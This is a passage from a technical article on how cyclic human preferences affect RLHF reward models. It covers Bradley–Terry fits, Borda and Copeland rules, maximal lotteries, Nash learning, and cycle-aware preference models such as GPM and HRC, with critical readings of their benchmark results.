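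which is positive only when w is greater than 2. A developer could therefore change which answer comes first by collecting more labels on one pair, without any change in the judges' preferences. Collecting more labels in the original proportions would only make the wrong order more certain.

Xing attributes such data to uneven attention. In this example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but judges pay much closer attention when they compare B with C. More labels of the same kind cannot separate rewards from attention and bias. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own fixed bias, any rewards are compatible with the data. Without such biases, only rewards in the order A, B, C are compatible with this example, though the gaps between them remain unknown. The majorities would then give the right ranking, while the Bradley–Terry fit gets it wrong.

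### How much information the fit loses

Xing also derives an approximation for how much the cyclic part adds to the loss. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are on the pair i and j, and $c_{ij}$ the cyclic part of its log odds. For small log odds, the best possible scores have an average loss that exceeds the loss from predicting with the true probabilities by about

$$\tfrac18\sum_{\{i,j\}}\rho_{ij}\,c_{ij}^2.$$

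The factor of one eighth comes from two approximations that hold when the probability is near 50%. An error of c in the log odds changes the probability by about c/4, and an error of d in the probability adds about 2d² to the loss. Substituting c/4 for d gives 2(c/4)² = c²/8.

The rule remains useful when the log odds are fairly large. In Condorcet's paradox with two-to-one majorities, the cyclic part is log 2 on every pair, so the rule gives an extra loss of 0.060, and the exact value is 0.057. For the Chatbot Arena votes, Xing predicted a loss of 0.0038 bits per vote, and the measured loss was 0.0034. The rule is less accurate in the example above with ε = 0.4, where it gives 0.056 instead of 0.042.

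A small loss does not guarantee the right order. With ε = 0.1, the extra loss in Xing's example is about 0.0035, or 0.5% of the loss from predicting 50% every time, but B still ranks above A. A smaller ε can make the extra loss arbitrarily small without correcting the order. The cyclic share of the squared log odds is a better warning sign here, because it stays at 31% for every ε.

### The link with the Borda count

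When judges compare every pair equally often, one can predict the order of the fitted scores without fitting them. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2024 that the Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count, which for each option i is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}P(i \text{ over } j).$$

Xiao and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count. At the best fit, each option's Borda count equals its predicted number of wins, the sum of $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ over all the other options. If one option scores higher than another, it has a higher predicted chance of beating every third option, and it is also predicted to beat the other option. It therefore has more predicted wins and a higher Borda count. The proof holds whether or not the preferences are cyclic, but it requires the same number of comparisons on every pair and a separate score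 for each option.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. A fitted reward is therefore highest for red, although three of the five people like blue best. With green's score set to 0, the fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% prefer blue to red.

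Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this outcome counterintuitive, but it is defensible, since red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. Green's influence is harder to defend, because all five people rank green below red. Without the comparisons involving green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Each additional colour that everyone ranks just like green would add five wins to red and only three to blue. The reward for an answer can therefore depend on which other answers the chatbot happened to generate for the same prompt.

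IPO also ranks answers by their Borda count. If judges compare all pairs equally often and each answer has its own implicit reward, the best reward for an answer is the sum of 2p − 1 over the other answers, divided by the total number of answers. Here p is the answer's win rate against each of the others.

### When the fit agrees with the majorities

Researchers have studied this question using conditions from voting theory. A method satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it returns the ranking that agrees with every majority whenever such a ranking exists. It satisfies Pareto optimality if it ranks one option above another whenever every judge prefers the first. Whether training with the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies these conditions depends on the form of the reward and on the comparisons.

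| Form of the reward | Comparisons | Majority consistency | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each answer | Every pair, by every judge | can fail | holds |
| A separate score for each answer | Every pair, one label each | holds | can fail |
| A separate score for each answer | Every pair, reduced to the majority's choice | holds | holds |
| Linear in fixed features | No special design | can fail | can fail |
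| Linear in fixed features | Evenly spread directions, equal lengths | can fail | holds |

Majority consistency can fail in the first case. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green agrees with every majority, but the fit puts red first. Pareto optimality holds because an option that every judge prefers to another has a higher Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues prove that majority consistency holds when every pair has exactly one label. The Borda count is then the number of wins. If a ranking of n answers agrees with every label, the top answer has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to 0. An answer that beats every other also has the most wins, even if there is a cycle among the rest. Pareto optimality can fail because the labels may be cyclic. With one label each for A over B, B over C and C over A, the only label on A and B favours A, but the two have equal rewards.

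Their proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum, which it doesn't when a ranking fits single labels. But the conclusion still holds for the squared penalty. At the minimum of the penalised loss,

$$w_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\lambda r_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins. An answer with a higher score has a larger right-hand side, so the scores follow the number of wins for any positive λ. The example with A, B, C, D and E went wrong because judges had compared only four of its ten pairs.

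Xiao and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. That seems too optimistic. With one label per pair, the "majority" is a single annotator, and the theorem guarantees agreement with the labels rather than with most people. If one of the five people judged red against blue, the label would have a 40% chance of favoring red. The theorem also applies only when each answer has its own score. Suppose the same three kinds of answer appear on thousands of prompts, each pair has one label, and the network gives every answer of a kind the same reward. The labels then average out to proportions, and the rewards follow the Borda count again.

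For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose counting each pair once, as a win for the majority's choice. The scores then rank answers by their number of majority wins, which is the Copeland rule. Blue would have two wins, red one and green none, so the order would match the majorities. But this treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%, so the gaps between the scores no longer measure how strongly people preferred an answer. RLHF depends on those gaps, so a chatbot trained on these scores may be unsuitable even if their order is correct.

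### Rewards that depend on features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a reward that is a linear function of fixed features can violate both conditions, even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this result applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and to any other convex loss that never falls as a prediction gets worse, provided the loss can go below its value for equal rewards.

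Hollender and Kraiczy explain the counterexample in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Each answer has two features, with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). One group of judges values the sum of the features and ranks the answers a, b, c. A smaller group prefers a lower first feature and ranks them c, b, a. The majority is the same size on every pair, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The only linear reward that spaces these answers evenly uses the first feature alone.

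If we add an answer c′ very close to c, with slightly less of the first feature, slightly more of the second and a higher sum, both groups prefer c′ to c. But the two answers are so close that comparing them barely affects the loss, and the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks c above c′. Their rewards are nearly equal because their features are nearly the same, so a chatbot trained with a moderate penalty would produce them in almost the same proportions as before. The violation therefore matters more for someone who needs the exact ranking than for the chatbot's average behaviour.

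Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting the size of the reward's weights can cause the same error with a single, perfectly consistent judge. Pairs of answers with very different features dominate the loss, so the fit uses the limited weights mainly to separate those pairs and can misrank a close pair. Without the limit, the weights would grow indefinitely, but they would eventually reproduce all the judge's comparisons.

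More flexible rewards do not remove the problem entirely. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a dataset of d(d + 1) + 2 answers (eight for degree 2) and three judges on which the best fit violates both conditions. They prove that Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their weights have a suitable limit. For each fixed model size, the proofs use a dataset that is too large for the model, so they don't show that a large network would fail on an ordinary dataset, where it might have enough capacity to give every answer its own score.

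Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. No group of comparisons then dominates the fit. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody compared, but majority consistency can still fail. Real answers are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how developers select and weight comparisons.

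Dong and colleagues say this paper shows that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both conditions, but that is more than its theorems prove. Hollender and Kraiczy mention a 2025 reweighted loss by Procaccia and colleagues, but that loss addresses the influence of near-copies, like the extra colours that raised red's lead over blue.

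## What to do when no single ranking fits

Suppose judges compare each pair of three answers equally often, and prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 65% of the time. The majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The individual judges may still be consistent, because the three probabilities add up to 1.8, and judges who each follow a consistent ranking can produce a total of up to 2. Depending on what caused the cycle, a developer can force a ranking, keep the cycle and randomise between the answers, or settle for less than a full ranking.

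### Three answers to the same cycle

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. If three pairs have 100 judgments each, with minorities of 45, 40 and 35, every ranking contradicts at least 45 + 40 + 35 = 120 judgments. Each majority that a ranking reverses adds its margin, the majority judgments minus the minority judgments, to that total.

| Ranking | Majority reversed | Margin | Judgments contradicted |
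|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | A over B | 10 | 130 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 20 | 140 |
| A, B, C | C over A | 30 | 150 |

The other three rankings each reverse two majorities and contradict at least 150 judgments, so Kemeny's rule gives B, C, A. This is the most likely ranking if a true order exists and each judgment independently contradicts it with the same probability. At the best-fitting error rate of 43%, the data are about 15 times as likely under B, C, A as under C, A, B. But under this model, A's expected number of wins in its 100 comparisons with B is only 43. A won 55, more than two standard errors above that, so the model looks doubtful.

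The Borda count adds up each answer's win rates. A gets 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, B gets 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, and C gets 0.40 + 0.65 = 1.05, so B and C tie above A. They also tie under Bradley–Terry, with scores 0.20 higher than A's. The Borda count ignores the cyclic part of the preferences and ranks answers only by their average performance. The tie is fragile, since HodgeRank, applied to the log odds, puts C ahead of B by 0.003.

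A maximal lottery keeps all three majorities and chooses at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines it as a distribution over answers whose expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero. To find it here, let the lottery choose the answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. If it uses all three, each must have an expected margin of zero against it, since otherwise one of them would beat it. For A and B this means

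$$10\,p_B-30\,p_C=0,\qquad 20\,p_C-10\,p_A=0.$$

B is therefore three times as likely as C, and A is twice as likely as C, so the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Linear programming can find the lottery for any number of answers.

This method assumes that the majorities would persist with more labels. It protects against the worst case. An opponent who knows that the developer always shows B can show A and win 55% of the time, but no opponent can win more than half the time on average against the lottery.

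### Properties of maximal lotteries

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) credits Kreweras with first considering maximal lotteries in 1965 and Fishburn with independently proposing them in 1984. It also shows that the maximal lottery is unique for almost every set of voter preferences.

When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the example with five people and three colours, it always picks blue, however many colours similar to green join the list. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that the method is well suited to training chatbots because it has this property and needs only pairwise data. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties and no answer beats all the others, the lottery chooses among at least three answers. It can't choose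 between exactly two, because one would beat the other and the lottery would never pick the loser.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the lottery can violate monotonicity, meaning an answer can lose probability when judges like it more. In the example, if A's win rate against B rises from 55% to 65% and nothing else changes, A's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. This happens because A's share is the margin between B and C divided by the sum of all the margins, and A's larger win over B increases only that sum.

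A small change in one win rate can also change the shares a lot. If A beat B only 50.1% of the time, B's share would be about 60%. At 49.9%, B would beat both others and its share would jump to 100%.

### Removing comparisons to force a ranking

A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no directed cycle. The remaining arrows form a maximum acyclic subgraph. In the three-answer cycle, removing any one arrow is enough. If each arrow is weighted by its margin, the minimum set is the one with the smallest total margin, and it contains exactly the majorities that Kemeny's ranking reverses.

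Finding this set is NP-hard. In practice, the difficulty depends on the size of the strongly connected components, since every cycle lies inside one. A computer can check all 40,320 rankings of a component with eight answers, but a component with 30 has more than 10³² rankings and requires a better algorithm or an approximation.

Eades, Lin and Smyth proposed a fast greedy method in 1993. It builds the ranking from both ends:

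1. Move any answer that no remaining answer beats to the front.
2. Move any answer that beats no remaining answer to the back.
3. If neither kind exists, move the answer with the most wins minus losses to the front.

It then removes every arrow that points backwards in the finished order. On our cycle, each answer has one win and one loss, so the choice of which to put first is arbitrary. Using margins instead of wins doesn't break the tie, because B and C both have a net margin of +10. Putting B first gives Kemeny's ranking, but putting C first gives C, A, B, which reverses a larger majority.

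### Topological Consensus Rewards

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) uses this greedy method to train chatbots. For each prompt, the chatbot writes several answers and an AI judge compares every pair. The paper's method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), removes the backward arrows and gives each answer a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The training algorithm then rescales each prompt's rewards to a common mean and spread.

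TCR assumes that cycles come from random errors. If the judge produces a perfect three-way cycle, the answers have equal win rates, so the chatbot can learn nothing from them. TCR removes one of the three judgments and assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −1. After rescaling, these are the same as the rewards for three answers that the judge ranked consistently. The chatbot therefore learns a definite order that depends on an arbitrary choice of which judgment to remove.

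The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. It ran each method five times and measured the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Elo | 52.0 | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 | 1.1 |

TCR's lead of 0.9 points over Elo has a standard error of about 0.7. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.5, which isn't enough to show an improvement. The lead over HodgeRank is even smaller. Scores also vary between experiments. In a comparison of judge prompts, TCR scored 51.8 with what appears to be the same prompt.

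That comparison provides better evidence of a small gain. TCR beat Elo with all four prompts, by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs were independent. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, TCR's lead on the first turn also exceeded the variation between runs. On WritingBench, TCR led clearly with the 14-billion-parameter model but not with an 8-billion-parameter one.

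It is less clear that removing cycles caused these gains. When a group of answers contains no cycle, TCR removes nothing, and its rescaled rewards equal those from win rates if ties count as half a win. The two methods then differ only on groups with cycles, which made up 6.7% of groups of four answers for this judge and prompt, though cycles would be more common in larger groups. An improvement of more than a point would have to come entirely from these groups.

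### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea of a maximal lottery to training. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads the prompt and two answers and estimates P(y over y′). They then look for the chatbot π that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

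P(π over π′) is the probability that a judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this solution is the maximal lottery.

As in RLHF, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model μ. The first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \text{ over } \pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu),$$

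where KL measures how far one distribution is from another and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With a positive τ, the equilibrium is always unique.

Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, much as players of rock, paper, scissors can keep chasing each other's last move. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a mixture of the current and starting models:

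$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau},\qquad
\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,e^{\eta_t P(y \text{ over } \pi_t^{\mu})},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Each step makes an answer more likely if it tends to beat the mixture. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the latest model's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so there is no need to store and average earlier models.

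An ideal preference model estimates separately, for each pair, the probability that judges prefer one response to the other. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, its estimates don't depend on how often judges compare each pair, so developers could keep the model and add to it as the chatbot changes. With limited data, its accuracy still depends on which pairs they collect.

Munos and colleagues tested their method, Nash-MD, on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD variant beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Variants with other mixing settings had win rates from 28.4% to 56.1%. The researchers say they did not design the experiment to show that either approach is superior, since the quality of the underlying reward and preference models also matters.

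Their results contain a small cycle. The RLHF model beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one Nash-MD variant 50.1% of the time, and that variant beat the RLHF model 50.1% of the time. These margins could easily be noise. The best Nash-MD variant beat all 13 other models, so a maximal lottery over the 14 would choose it every time despite the cycle.

### Models that represent cycles

A preference model that takes two answers together as input has to run on every pair. For 16 answers, that means 120 runs, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders, while a reward model needs 16. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the General Preference Model (GPM) to avoid running the model on every pair. GPM runs once on each answer and outputs a list of numbers instead of a single reward.

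In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log odds that i beats j are

$$s(i \text{ over } j)=a_i b_j-a_j b_i.$$

Swapping the answers changes the sign, as it should. If every $b_i$ is 1, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise it can produce cycles. For example, the pairs (1, 0) for A, (−0.49, 0.20) for B and (−0.49, −0.62) for C reproduce the probabilities of 55%, 60% and 65%. Larger versions add several such terms and, with enough of them, can represent any set of log odds. The implemented model fixes the length of each answer's list and lets the prompt set the weight of each term.

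The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* introduced in 2026, adds a separate reward:

$$s(i \text{ over } j)=r_i-r_j+v_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

The vector $v_i$ plays the same role as the list of numbers in the GPM, and the matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when $i$ and $j$ swap. The extra reward helps when one answer beats every member of a cycle.

The two-number GPM cannot represent this case. If we draw each answer as an arrow from the origin to the point $(a_i,b_i)$, one answer beats another exactly when the second lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. All the answers that D beats therefore lie within the same half-turn. Each of them beats those further anticlockwise within that half-turn, so they cannot form a cycle. Larger versions of the GPM can represent some such cases, but for every fixed size there is a cycle that a GPM of that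 size cannot combine with an overall winner. HRC can represent this case by simply giving the winner a high enough reward.

HRC's two terms should correspond to the score part and the cyclic part, but this requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained model, the average of its unit-length vectors was about (0.13, −0.51). To see the effect, write each vector as the average m plus a remainder $u_i$. The last term then equals

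$$u_i^{\top}Wm-u_j^{\top}Wm+u_i^{\top}Wu_j.$$

The first two terms are a difference of scores, so the supposedly cyclic term also contains part of the ranking. A large value of the cyclic term does not by itself show that preferences are cyclic.

For a fixed set of options, Singh and Davidov look for a small set of cyclic triangles, which is easier to interpret than a neural network. They add triangles to the scores one at a time and keep only those that the data support, but the result doesn't predict preferences for new options.

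### Tests on constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No strict ranking can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so if the tests cover all three equally, the best possible score for a ranking is 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry scores to random guessing, but the highest is close to this limit.

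The HRC paper added a fourth answer that beats all three members of a cycle. HRC learned to identify the winner faster than a four-number GPM and finished with higher accuracy, while a two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle. These experiments confirm that the models can represent the patterns they were designed for, but don't show how often such patterns occur in real preferences.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, the GPM raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Both GPM scores are the best among several sizes of the list of numbers that represents each answer. On the harder RewardBench 2, the advantage nearly disappears.

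| Network, on RewardBench 2 | Bradley–Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

HRC's gains are about a point, with no estimate of the variation between runs. Removing components that its designers consider useful raised the larger network's score by up to 0.6 points in one setting, so differences of this size may mean little. The researchers emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers, where the larger network scored 74.5%, against 73.5% for both alternatives. Judging by these percentages, there were 102 questions, so the scores differ by one question.

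More fundamentally, neither benchmark tests whether a model can represent cycles. Each labels some answers as better than others, and a ranking always fits those labels, so a Bradley–Terry reward with suitable features could score 100%. Any gain must come from something other than representing cycles, such as a more flexible output layer that learns better features.

Results from training chatbots are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared the GPM with Bradley–Terry rewards in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0. Chatbots trained with the GPM had a higher raw win rate in all 12, but their answers were longer. After the benchmark's correction for length, they did worse in ten.

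HRC did better on Arena-Hard. With preference models based on the smaller network, its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the GPM. However, this result came from a schedule that changes the weights of HRC's two terms during training. In round t, the reward difference has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in the first round and a weight of only 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the reward difference. Because the schedule gives the cyclic term less weight, the higher win rate is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

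### Objections to keeping the cycles

Critics object to the amount of computation these methods require. A pairwise preference model needs many more runs than a reward model, and Nash learning also requires generating answers from an opponent. The GPM and HRC avoid the extra runs by processing each answer once. Nash-MD reduces the extra generation by using a single opponent, but training is still more complicated than fitting a reward model.

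Optimisation is also harder. Nash-MD's guarantee assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which a large neural network cannot make. Even with exact updates, guaranteeing a KL distance of 0.1 would take 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves faster convergence for a related algorithm when the cyclic part is small, but the best step size depends on how small it is.

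Some people will object to random answers. For example, a lottery between three doses would be unacceptable to a user who asks for a medical dose. Supporters can reply that no fixed choice satisfies every majority in a cycle, and that variety may be desirable when a question asks for an opinion. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes advocates who considered choosing by lottery perfectly fair but accepted that the public might need educating about it first.

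Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than a single best answer. Kim and colleagues reply that it does not represent groups in proportion to their size. If 51% of judges prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always chooses that answer. Even when preferences form a cycle, the lottery's probabilities need not match the share of judges who favour each answer. In our example, anyone whose favourite is A must prefer it to C, so A can be the favourite of at most 35% of judges. Likewise, B can be the favourite of at most 45%. C must therefore be the favourite of at least 20%, but the lottery chooses it only 17% of the time. It chooses B 50% of the time, more than B's largest possible share.

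Koriyama and Liang also call the Nash objective pessimistic, because it assumes the strongest possible opponent, which a deployed chatbot may never face. They propose starting with one answer and repeatedly replacing it with another, where an answer is more likely to be drawn the more strongly people prefer it to the current one. The chatbot then gives each answer with the frequency at which it appears in this process over the long run.

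The most practical objection is that all this effort makes little difference when cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the cyclic part is small, both their method and Nash learning stay close to an RLHF solution. "Small" here is relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and that both methods work with log odds:

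| Penalty | RLHF: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29%, 35%, 35% | 29%, 36%, 35% |
| 0.1 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 26%, 52%, 22% |

With the stronger penalty, the two chatbots are almost identical, although the majorities form a cycle. With the weaker one, A's share differs between them by 20 percentage points. Before replacing the reward model, a developer who finds a real cycle should therefore check whether it changes the trained chatbot.

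### Reporting tied groups

A leaderboard can rank groups of options and leave the order within each group open. The groups can be the strongly connected components of the win graph, ordered by topological sorting. If A, B and C form a cycle, D beats all three, and all four beat E, then D comes first, A, B and C share second place, and E comes last.

In training, one can give A, B and C the same reward. The chatbot then keeps producing them in their original proportions relative to one another, while still learning to produce D more often and E less often. This discards the 65% preference for C over A, but avoids choosing an order that the comparisons don't support. However, one large cycle can put nearly every option in the same group, leaving very few options ranked against each other.

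Uncertainty is another reason to leave options unranked. Suppose each pair in our example has 200 labels. The majorities for B over C and C over A are clearly different from a tie, but the majority for A over B is not. The two clear majorities fit the ranking B, C, A, so the data do not yet establish a cycle. With 1,000 labels per pair and the same percentages, all three majorities would be clear, and treating the options as a tied group would be more accurate than ranking them.

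Treating every unclear result as a tie does not always sort the items into tied groups, because A may tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. In that case, the report should list the pairs whose order is established rather than declare a three-way tie.

### Separating annotators or criteria

If different people have different rankings, a developer can fit a ranking or reward for each group. This requires knowing who gave each label and having enough judgments from each person to find the groups. Pairwise totals alone give only a range for the share of judges who favour each answer. In our example, if everyone has a strict ranking, A is the favourite of 15–35% of judges, B of 25–45%, and C of 20–40%. Kim and colleagues use such ranges to train a chatbot that is guaranteed to give each group's favourite at least some fraction of that group's possible share. They also offer a setting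 that moves the result towards an answer that beats all others, when one exists.

Separating the groups leaves open whose preferences should count. If users can choose between styles, the developer can offer both. If everyone must receive the same answer, someone has to decide how to weigh the groups. Fitting one reward to all the labels sets those weights implicitly.

If annotators rate accuracy, clarity and tone separately, a weighted sum of the ratings gives a ranking even when their overall choices form a cycle. People can then criticize the weights, and a developer can require a minimum level of accuracy before tone counts.

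### Choosing which labels to buy

If the comparisons contain no loops, the developer should first collect more labels to create some, preferably short loops chosen before seeing the outcomes. For a prompt with two answers, this means having people compare a third answer with each of them.

When a cycle appears, the best pair to label again is usually the one where changing the fewest labels would reverse the result and remove the cycle. In our example, that is A against B. Suppose each pair has 100 labels, the developer can collect 600 more, and the A against B result stays at 55%. Spreading the new labels evenly across the pairs would leave the combined result for A and B about 1.7 standard errors from a tie. If all 600 went to A and B, the new labels alone would put it about 2.4 standard errors from a tie. Using only the new labels for the test avoids the bias from choosing a pair because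 its first result looked odd.

The extra labels should not give that pair more influence on the fitted scores. The developer can prevent this by weighting the pairs equally. The developer should collect the new labels from the same people to test whether individual choices are stable, or from new people to test whether the majority preference holds more widely.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

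| Diagnosed cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| No loops, so consistency is untested | Compare a third answer with both existing ones |
| Too few labels or random mistakes | Repeat the weakest pair; use Kemeny's rule or fitted scores if a ranking is needed now |
| Position bias | Show every pair in both orders and average the results |
| A ranking fits the majorities, but Bradley–Terry scores do not | Use the ranking for ordering and direct comparisons for win rates |
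| Groups of annotators with different rankings | Fit each group separately, or choose explicitly how to share the answers between them |
| Criteria that conflict | Collect separate ratings and state the weights |
| A reward network without the relevant features | Add the missing features, such as the topic of the prompt |
| A stable cycle in one judge's preferences | Report a tied group, or use a preference model and a lottery if random answers are acceptable |
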